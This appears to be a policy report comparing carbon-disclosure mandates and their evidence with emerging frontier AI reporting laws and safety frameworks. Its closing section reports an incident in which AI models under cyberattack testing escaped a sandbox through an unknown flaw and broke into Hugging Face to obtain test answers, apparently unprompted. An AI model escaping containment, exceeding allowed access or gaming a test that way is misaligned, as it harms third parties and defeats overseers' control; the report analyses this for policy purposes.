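The SEC now argues that Congress let it require only information comparable to the business and financial items listed in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. In *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, Sara Dewey of Harvard Law School (2026) disputes this reading, pointing out that the 1933 act also allows the SEC to require "such other information" as investors need. The agency has used its powers more broadly for decades, requiring companies to disclose environmental risks from the 1970s and executive stock pay from the 1990s. Dewey warns that if courts accept the narrow reading, future commissions would struggle to require disclosure of emerging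 risks that aren't plainly financial. An SEC rule on AI safety would probably face the same objection.

The EPA's programme is older and was fully operating when the agency proposed cutting it back in September 2025. The proposal would end reporting for most types of plant and suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. The EPA argued that the law did not require most of the programme and that the cuts could save companies up to $2.4 billion.

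The proposal divided the interests of the industries it was supposed to help. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, August 2026) described an oil and gas industry that wanted weaker methane reporting but was trying to save the federal system it relies on. For example, companies that store carbon dioxide underground have used their reports to the EPA to support claims for a federal tax credit. EDGI, a network that monitors federal environmental data, also uses the reported figures to assign responsibility for emissions in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026).

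### The EU's retreat

The EU narrowed its law before most of the companies it covered had filed a report. In February 2025, amid worries about European competitiveness, the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. The first directive, in April, postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. The second became law in February 2026 and raised the size threshold to the level in the table, which exempted the great majority of the 50,000 companies. It also dropped plans for additional industry-specific standards.

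EFRAG meanwhile simplified the ESRS. Its December 2025 draft cut required data points by 61% but kept both kinds of materiality. Companies were due to apply the new version from the 2027 financial year. The ISSB also loosened IFRS S2 in December 2025, but far less, mostly by letting banks and insurers leave out some of the emissions linked to their deals and policies.

The European Central Bank supported simplification but warned that such a sharp cut in coverage would deprive it of data it needed to judge banks' climate risks. It suggested keeping companies with 500 to 1,000 employees under lighter rules, but the EU did not adopt the suggestion.

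### California and the First Amendment

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions each year, and SB 261 requires those with over $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks every two years. Both apply to companies that do business in the state, including private ones that the SEC's rule would not have covered. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court that later heard the case estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

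The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. They argued mainly that the laws violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The district judge, Otis Wright, refused to block either law. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court suspended SB 261 during the appeal and let SB 253 continue.

The rules for SB 253 were late. Linklaters' *California SB 253 CARB defers first year reporting deadline to November 10* (2026) reports that the California Air Resources Board approved a regulation in February 2026, then withdrew it for changes and moved the first deadline from August to November. The final version took effect on 12 October, less than a month before reports were due. Companies that had not been collecting emissions data in December 2024 could send a letter saying so instead of a report.

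The Ninth Circuit ruled on 9 November, the day before the deadline. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) sets out how the court treated each kind of disclosure:

- Scopes 1 and 2 are commercial speech, because they are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. The state therefore needed only a substantial interest and a reasonably fitted rule. The court wrote that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets" and allowed them to continue. It also credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7% to 8% under similar mandates.
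- Scope 3 is not commercial speech, because it mostly concerns what suppliers and customers do. California then had to show that it had no less burdensome way to achieve its aims, and the court found that it probably could not.
- SB 261 probably fails the same strict test in full, because it requires companies to give opinions on a contested question.

The judges all agreed to block SB 261, and Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked SB 253 as well (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

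The court's objection to Scope 3 resembles the one Kaplan and Ramanna made as accountants. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges noted that companies would have to collect data from other firms or rely on industry averages and proxies. In the judges' view, neither would be accurate enough to justify the burden when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The GHG Protocol allows averages and proxies so that companies can attempt Scope 3 at all, which helped the voluntary standard spread but also gave the court a reason to block the law that referred to it.

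On SB 261, the court distinguished records of past emissions from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and from judgements about how climate change should shape a company's strategy. It said California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly. Direct regulation would burden most companies far more than writing a report, but it would not compel speech.

A court might draw a similar line between the disclosures that AI developers publish. A developer's score on a specified test of its own model resembles Scope 1 reporting. A risk report, which contains predictions and judgements, is closer to the reporting required by SB 261, and an account of what customers do with a model resembles Scope 3 reporting. The analogy is loose, and a court might give more weight to preventing a catastrophe than to informing investors. Still, anyone drafting a standard that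 may later become law would be wise to separate factual items from judgements, so that the factual items can survive if a court blocks the judgements.

The ruling decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the suit continues. Judge Wright must still determine whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be blocked too. The Chamber plans to seek permanent injunctions. Ceres, an NGO that works with investors on climate, has restated its support for both laws.

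### Was the retreat justified?

Supporters of the retreat mostly start with cost. The SEC estimates that repeal would save companies about $4.9 billion a year over ten years. Dewey replies that the real saving is probably smaller, since many companies already collect the data for other purposes, and that the SEC never estimated what investors would lose. Both points are fair, but Dewey wrote in June 2026 and expected California's laws to keep companies collecting data. The Ninth Circuit has since blocked much of what those laws required.

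The SEC's argument has a similar weakness. The SEC assures investors that foreign mandates, California's rules and voluntary reporting will continue to supply much of the information, and it cites the EU's simplification as evidence for a more flexible approach. If each regulator relies on the others to keep collecting data, they could all cut back at once and lose much of it.

Opponents of the SEC rule also doubt that the disclosures are useful. The SEC says its existing rules already bring out whatever is material and that more detail could confuse investors. Public pension managers disagreed in their comments on the repeal, saying that mandatory disclosure gives them valuable information they can't always get otherwise (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The SEC accepts that repeal would make it harder for investors to take climate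 into account when valuing companies. Its argument is stronger for a reader interested in one company's prospects than for one who wants to compare hundreds of companies.

Carbon reporting rules have drawn sovereignty objections both within the US and between the US and the EU. The SEC says its 2024 rule intruded on the states' authority over corporate governance, even though the same administration has tried to limit state climate laws. Dewey expects the result to be a patchwork of state mandates, which federal securities law was meant to avoid. The US government has also objected to the CSRD's reach over American companies, and in a joint trade statement of August 2025 the EU undertook to ensure that the directive did not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. Similar objections are likely in AI, because a few countries host nearly all the frontier developers and many others will want those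 developers' reports.

### What survived a change of government

The UK mandate has the best record of surviving changes of government. A Labour government passed the act behind it, a Conservative-led coalition wrote the regulations, a Conservative government extended them, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept them. Each later government had a statute to build on, and compliance cost companies little because they only had to report emissions they could work out from fuel and electricity bills.

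The SEC's rule had neither advantage. It depended on a three-to-two vote and a disputed reading of old statutes, and the SEC suspended it within a month, so no company filed under it. Concessions on Scope 3, company size and assurance did not satisfy its opponents, who objected to the SEC requiring climate disclosure at all. A clear instruction from Congress might have helped, though the EPA had something similar and still proposed to dismantle most of its reporting programme.

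The EPA programme outlasted Trump's first term, and by his second it had users in the regulated industries who had practical reasons to defend it. A new rule has no such users on its first day. The drafters of an AI standard could try to attract them early, for instance by designing a standard report that developers can show to insurers or large customers instead of answering each one's questionnaire.

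Scope 1 and 2 requirements have held up better than any other part of carbon reporting. They remain in UK law, in the EU's amended directive and, for now, in California. Scope 3 requirements also remain in the EU, though for far fewer companies, and under IFRS S2 in countries whose regulators have kept them. In the US, the SEC left Scope 3 out of its final rule, and the Ninth Circuit blocked California's Scope 3 requirement before any company had to report.

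## How reliable carbon reports are and whether they cut emissions

The Ninth Circuit treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as facts, doubted the accuracy of Scope 3 figures, and credited studies finding that companies cut emissions once they had to report them. Researchers have tested all of these points. Scope 1 figures look fairly consistent, Scope 2 reporting has a large loophole, and Scope 3 figures are about as unreliable as the judges thought. The evidence on emissions cuts is more divided.

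### Do the figures agree?

Investors often buy emissions figures from data providers, which collect what companies publish and estimate the rest. In *Corporate carbon performance data*, Busch, Johnson and Pioch (2022) found that providers agreed less on their own estimates than on the figures they took from company reports. They warn that the choice of data can change the results of academic studies. *Corporate carbon emissions data for equity and bond portfolios* compares their study, which covered six providers, with two similar studies of four and three providers. All three studies found high consistency for direct emissions.

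Agreement between providers is only weak evidence of accuracy, because two providers that copy the same wrong number from a company's report will agree. Some providers also make mistakes when copying, and Altiorem's *Quality matters* lists these extraction errors alongside inconsistent reporting by companies.

CDP's database has similar problems, because nobody has to check the answers companies send in. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) compared the answers that 56 large technology companies gave CDP in 2019 with the companies' own published reports. Half of the companies published lower Scope 3 emissions than they had given CDP.

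Klaaßen and Stoll then looked for gaps in the CDP answers. The GHG Protocol divides Scope 3 into 15 categories and sets a minimum boundary for each. The companies supplied 380 category figures and omitted another 282. Of the supplied figures, 15% fell short of the boundary, for example because a company counted only some means of transport under business travel. Use of sold products is often one of the largest categories, but 43% of the companies gave no figure for it. Klaaßen and Stoll filled the gaps with estimates based on the median of similar companies, which raised the group's emissions total from 360 to 751 million tonnes and quadrupled the median company's footprint.

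The estimate of 751 million tonnes is probably high. Klaaßen and Stoll treated a missing category as relevant unless the company said it had no such emissions, and they never revised a figure downwards. But the mismatch between companies' own reports and their CDP answers doesn't depend on any estimate.

Following a voluntary standard did not guarantee complete reporting either. Software companies that reported under the Global Reporting Initiative's sustainability standards typically left out more than those that didn't, while hardware makers that used the standards typically left out less than those that didn't. CDP's questionnaire follows the GHG Protocol's categories, so the companies had a common format, but readers still could not compare their figures.

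### How certificates take Scope 2 to zero

For Scope 2, a company can read its electricity use off a bill, but converting that use into emissions is harder. Under the location-based method, the company multiplies its use by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The market-based method instead counts the emissions from the power the company has contracted to buy, including through certificates that renewable generators may sell separately from the electricity.

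Suppose the bakery with the early-morning ovens uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, 600 of them at night, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour. It buys certificates for 1,000 megawatt-hours from a solar farm that was already running. The last row of the table shows what the bakery would report under hourly matching, using the grid average for its night-time electricity.

| Method | Electricity used (MWh) | Covered by certificates (MWh) | Reported Scope 2 (tonnes) |
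|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 1,000 | not counted | 400 |
| Market-based, matched over the year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 1,000 | 400 | 240 |

The bakery uses the same power in every row, and the power stations that run its ovens at night burn the same fuel. If income from certificates had paid for a new solar farm, some of the reduction would be real, but the bakery would report zero either way. Since 2015 the GHG Protocol has required companies with access to such certificates to report both figures, though they can choose which to use for their climate targets.

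Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a partnership that includes WRI. Most of the Scope 2 cuts that these companies reported between 2015 and 2019 came from renewable energy certificates, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The researchers estimated that the real reduction was closer to 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*. Bloomberg's *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports that if the accounting rules stayed the same, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts that companies had pledged would not be real either. These estimates assume that the certificates rarely lead to new renewable power, which some buyers would dispute.

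*Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025) found that a small group of companies had replaced doubtful certificates with better ones and would look better under stricter accounting rules.

GHG Protocol defends its two proposed reforms, hourly matching and deliverability, partly by arguing that they would make Scope 2 figures more accurate. Trellis reports that only 12% of the businesses that responded to the consultation were in support. The main objections to hourly matching were that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that it would be hard to administer and audit, and that it should be optional. The first objection deserves some weight, because even a badly matched certificate gives a renewable generator some income. But many of these businesses also stand to report higher emissions if the rule passes.

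Meanwhile, SBTi will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Readers could then see the bakery's problem without waiting for GHG Protocol to settle which figure is correct. An AI standard could similarly require a developer that reports test results with its misuse filters on to report them with the filters off as well.

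### Did emissions fall?

Emissions can fall after a reporting mandate for other reasons, such as changes in fuel prices or factory closures, so most researchers compare companies under the mandate with similar companies outside it. If the first group cuts its emissions by 10% and the second by 2%, they attribute roughly the difference, 8 percentage points, to the mandate. This method works only if both groups' emissions would have changed by about the same percentage without the mandate.

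*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) studied the UK's 2013 carbon disclosure mandate by comparing 24 British listed companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries. It used independently verified emissions data from 2009 to 2018 that plants had to submit to the EU's emissions trading scheme. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

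Before the mandate, anyone could look up these plants' emissions in a public register and add them together. More than two-thirds of the British companies also took part in CDP. The mandate mainly added a requirement that companies publish a single total in an annual report that the board had to approve.

All 24 companies in the study are British, so another change peculiar to Britain could have produced the same result. Downar and colleagues left out power plants because the UK raised their carbon price in 2013, but they could not rule out an effect from other environmental disclosures in the same regulations. Their data also cover only direct emissions from European plants, so a company could appear to cut emissions by moving production outside Europe or by buying electricity instead of burning its own gas. Downar and colleagues put the effect at 14% to 18% in an earlier draft, so the estimate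 seems sensitive to method. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found a fall of about 16% after the same mandate, but it relied on companies' answers to CDP and on commercial estimates.

The EPA's reporting programme helps separate the effect of publishing emissions from the effect of measuring them, because plants began measuring in 2010 and the EPA first published the figures in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compares American plants with Canadian ones, since most large Canadian plants had already been reporting for years. American plants cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones after publication. They made no significant cut while they were reporting only to the EPA, although Tomar had to estimate their earlier emissions to test this. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement,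 which can't easily move production abroad.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, by Yang, Muller and Liang, covers the power plants that Tomar excluded. Plants that had to report lowered their emission rates by 7%, but Yang and colleagues found no reduction across the companies that owned them. Companies that also owned plants that did not have to report had shifted emissions to those plants.

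A study that follows only the reporting plants would miss such a shift. *Under Pressure?* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared the worldwide direct emissions of 263 US companies that owned reporting plants with those of 1,195 that did not. The companies with reporting plants improved their emissions per dollar of assets by about 18.5% more than the others, but their total emissions fell by less. Many of the figures were a data provider's estimates. The study also compared oil companies and utilities with health care and technology firms, though the result was similar when the comparison was limited to high-emission industries. The paper also cites a 2013 study by Matisoff that found no effect from reporting rules in individual US states.

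In a more recent comparison across countries, Tan, Luo and Su found that mandates reduced emissions in all three scopes, though the size of the reduction depended on national conditions. The Scope 3 result is hard to interpret, because a company can lower its Scope 3 figure by changing its method or leaving out a category.

Together, these studies make it plausible that the reporting plants cut their emissions by 7% or 8%. The evidence that companies' total emissions fell is much weaker.

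### Why publication might change behaviour

Tomar favors peer comparison as the explanation. A plant manager who sees that a rival burns less fuel for the same output learns that a cut is possible. After publication, the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20% to 31%, and plants that looked worse than their peers later made larger cuts. That second pattern appeared only when Tomar ranked the plants on figures that were public at the time, which makes it less likely that the managers were responding to something else.

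Peer comparison needs detailed data. The EPA often publishes figures for individual boilers and furnaces, despite objections from many manufacturers. Most of the 766 letters it received about the fuel-burning part of its proposal came from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive and wanted to report only a total for each plant, citing cost and trade secrets. AI developers could make the same objections to publishing details of their safeguards. Competitors would need those details to copy a better safeguard.

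The evidence that investors press companies to cut emissions is mixed. Yang and colleagues found larger cuts at plants with publicly traded owners, which they attribute to shareholders. *Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* cites an estimate that a company loses $212,000 in market value for every additional thousand tonnes it discloses. But Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from capital markets, customers or the general public. Plants in states whose senators favoured climate action made larger cuts, which suggests their owners worried about future laws. If so, a reporting rule may have less effect where nobody expects regulation to follow.

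Managers may also pay more attention to what they have to measure, but Tomar's results count against the simplest version of this idea, because measuring without publishing made no detectable difference. Tang and Demeritt (2018), in *Climate Change and Mandatory Carbon Reporting*, studied the reports of 176 large UK firms and interviewed 60 people involved in carbon reporting. Bauckloh and colleagues summarise the study as finding that reporting influenced firms' internal operations and public image more than their emissions.

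### What a mandate needs in order to work

These mechanisms can work only if companies file reports. France has required organisations with more than 500 employees to publish emissions reports since 2012. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) checked 2,124 private companies subject to the law and found that only 53% filed even one report between 2014 and 2021. Companies in carbon-intensive industries were the least likely to file. The penalty was at first only €1,500, and the paper found no evidence of active enforcement.

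The reports that companies filed were hard to compare. All of them gave Scope 1 and 2 figures, but only 47% gave Scope 3 figures, and only a quarter explained which parts of the company their figures covered. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to a lack of guidance on methods. Companies whose action plans contained numerical targets cut their emissions more, but the companies that filed twice were probably the ones already trying to reduce emissions.

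Companies also need practical ways to improve. *Navigating Emission Reduction*, a study of a disclosure rule in China, found that emissions fell only at firms with institutional support for reducing them. Similarly, if an AI developer discovered a weakness in its safeguards and had no known way to fix it, publishing the weakness would inform outsiders without making the model safer.

Two of the American findings matter for the design of an AI mandate. If Tomar is right that reporting only to a regulator changed nothing, a law requiring developers to report confidentially to a government office may do little to improve their conduct unless the office acts on the reports. If a rule covers only models above some threshold, a developer could do as the power companies did and move its riskier work to models or uses that the rule leaves out.

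The effect of an AI mandate would also be harder to measure. Downar and colleagues could estimate the UK mandate's effect because verifiers had been checking the same plants in the same way for years beforehand, and they could compare the companies it covered with more than a hundred that it didn't. AI has no such record and too few frontier developers to form a comparison group. Regulators who want to know whether a reporting rule makes models safer would have to start collecting consistent measurements before the rule takes effect.

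## What frontier AI developers report today

EU rules have applied since August 2025, and the largest frontier developers have had to report under California law since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. All four sets of rules require developers to describe how they manage severe risks, but developers still choose most of their own tests and thresholds. Lawmakers have written these mandates before a detailed reporting standard exists, whereas carbon accounting had one before governments required companies to report.

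### Four sets of rules and a questionnaire

California's law, SB 53, came a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced it with a text that largely copies California's. The new text also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, which was modelled on the other two, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

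The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that developers who follow the code are complying with the act. Developers who don't follow it have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported the code when it came out in July 2025, while Meta said it would not sign.

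The table below follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, it follows the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and for the EU, CSET and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The fines in the last column come from the AI Act.

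| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10²⁶ training operations | same | same | over 10²⁵ training operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | developers with revenue above $500 million | same | same | all developers of covered models |
| Documents | safety framework, model report, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | same, plus a statement of ownership | same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | safety framework, model report |
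| What is public | framework and model report, with redactions | same | same, plus the redacted audit report | summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | varies with severity, e.g. 2 days for critical infrastructure |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | same as New York | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
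| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words, as the risk that a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

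A large developer's framework has to address ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and handles risks from internal use. Its model report, which the laws call a transparency report, has to summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses, though they must also report incidents. The main penalties apply only to large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

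SB 53 opens with a finding that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its provisions standardise little beyond the headings developers report under. Each developer must describe how it defines a dangerous capability, but can choose its own definition. The law does not require developers to run the same tests. The state laws are therefore closer to compulsory disclosure frameworks than to reporting standards.

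They also keep some of the most useful material out of public view. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go to a state agency in confidence and are exempt from public records laws. Tomar's findings on the EPA programme give reason to doubt that such confidential reports will change much by themselves. Incident reports are also confidential, although each state will publish anonymised totals every year, with California starting in January 2027.

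The G7's reporting framework is broader and voluntary. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has used a questionnaire to ask developers of advanced AI how they follow a code of conduct the G7 agreed in 2023. Companies answer largely in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework sets no deadlines for reporting incidents and has no penalties. Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question, though the answers may describe very different tests.

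### Can one report serve several regimes?

A developer could probably write one framework and one model report for all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the states' shared template a de facto national standard. The remaining differences are mostly extra requirements. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, also calls for machine-readable summaries. A developer that followed the strictest state on every point would satisfy the others, although it would still have to file with three agencies.

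The EU's code is harder to combine with the state laws. Developers that follow it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The states' definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so a report written for California could leave it out. The code also requires developers to set measurable risk tiers in advance and to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, though it allows qualitative estimates.

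A longer report could cover all of that, but the EU's report and the states' report also have different readers. The EU's AI Office gets the complete, unredacted framework and a detailed model report, while the public may get nothing. In the US the public is the main reader, so developers may remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The same text can't serve both readers, so a developer would have to write a confidential version and cut it down for publication.

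The timing also differs. Under the EU's code, the model report is due before a model goes on the market. California's quarterly summaries also cover models that a developer uses internally and may never sell. A report timed for a launch could come months after the developer's staff began relying on the model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much of the EU's code and SB 53 can be combined in one framework. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU's code. The November 2025 version updated the August one by adding SB 53 as a source, marking which rules each passage came from, and adding a section on internal-use risk reports. METR warns that the framework may not fully comply with either set of rules.

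Incident reports have the least in common. The European Commission published a template for them in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). California and New York ask for the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could copy those four items from an EU report, but the EU and the states also define a reportable incident differently.

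### Two developers on the same risk

Nearly every frontier developer says it checks whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, so this risk should be among the easiest to compare. METR quotes the thresholds that developers were using in December 2025 and describes some of the tests in their model reports. The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Its last row comes from reports on two products from early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's deep research. Both companies have since released much stronger models.

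| | Anthropic (CBRN-3 threshold) | OpenAI (High threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Compared with what | threshold doesn't specify | tools available in 2021 |
| To do what | make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | create a known threat |
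| Which weapons | chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | biological, chemical |
| Evidence in the early-2025 reports | trials of how much the model helped novices, a test of automating pathogen acquisition, a public biology benchmark | a judgement that the model, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices |

A reader could reasonably treat the first row as a match, because the two companies worry about much the same person. But the different baselines in the third row prevent a direct comparison of their results. Suppose volunteers complete 20% of a planning exercise with the tools of 2021, 35% with today's search engines and chatbots, and 50% with a new model. A developer that uses the 2021 tools as its baseline would report a gain of 30 percentage points, while one that uses today's tools would report a gain of 15 for the same model, volunteers and exercise.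 As with the power plant that A and B share, testing more carefully would not remove the difference.

The thresholds in the fourth row also differ. A model that helps with making a weapon but not with using it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. The last row sets a list of tests beside a conclusion, so a reader can't tell from it which of the two models was more dangerous, or whether they were about equal.

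Other developers' scales make the comparison harder. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the additional harm it would expect at a severe scale, so applying it means estimating what attackers would do. Microsoft, like OpenAI, has levels called High and Critical, but a model that made a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to build might rate High at OpenAI and Critical at Microsoft. OpenAI's own scale has also changed, so even a reader following that one company over time would have to convert between scales. Its report on an earlier model, o1-preview, gave a "medium" rating, while the thresholds METR quotes for December 2025 run only from High to Critical.

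The developers' lists of risks don't match either. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered manipulation in their frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not list it. The EU's code requires all signatories to assess manipulation.

### How researchers score current practice

METR also counts how many of the twelve published frameworks contain each of nine common elements. All twelve include some safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds and eight say when the company would halt development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, and without that commitment a low score on a dangerous capability may result from too little effort by the testers.

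Counting elements makes the frameworks look more alike than they are. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, assesses them much more harshly. The researchers turned practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria and scored all twelve frameworks on each. They give a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a developer can dispute any of them.

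Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every framework in METR's count includes some form of accountability, but the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had thought of yet.

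The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the group's best practice on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Best practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, and other industries have shown how to do it. Copying could not bring their risk analysis to nearly as high a level, perhaps because some of the methods don't exist yet. A standard could therefore require detailed reporting on governance almost immediately but allow more time for risk estimates.

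There are good objections to the scores. The researchers admit that scoring is partly subjective, that they looked for commitments without judging their quality, and that a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. They also accept that a young field may naturally score badly against industries with decades of practice. Different weights could change the ranking.

The study also gives higher scores for precise commitments, which state laws now make risky. Developers often write that they "may consider" a measure or will act "as appropriate", and the study marks them down for it. But under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The attorney general can enforce a promise to pause development at a stated test result, but not a promise to consider pausing. Unless lawmakers specify minimum commitments, developers could respond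 to more serious enforcement by writing vaguer frameworks.

The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days, although nobody has to judge whether the justification is adequate.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so IBM's high score doesn't show that its models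 are safer than other companies' models.

In the AI Safety Index, experts grade companies on more than 30 indicators in six domains. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns for stricter control of AI, so companies with poor grades can dismiss the index as partisan. A more practical weakness is that some of the evidence comes from a survey of the companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) includes OpenAI's answer that it "has developed and continues to improve incident response programs", which almost any company could truthfully write.

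None of these projects can check what a developer tells them against its internal records, because that requires access as an auditor or as a reviewer invited by the company.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems that were not yet public.

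OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a computing environment with no internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

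California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The breach seems like exactly what an incident reporting law is for, but three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to tell the state only if the theft leads to someone being hurt.

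The remaining kind involves a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July and found each one uncertain:

- The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public doesn't know whether they tried to hide it.
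- OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside the sandbox, and probably not an attack on a real company.
- The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it is hard to connect to a disaster on the scale the law describes. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition the hardest to meet.

Their broader complaint is that the law makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has risen. A regulator often can't know either until it has investigated, and it needs the report to investigate. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably fall below their thresholds too.

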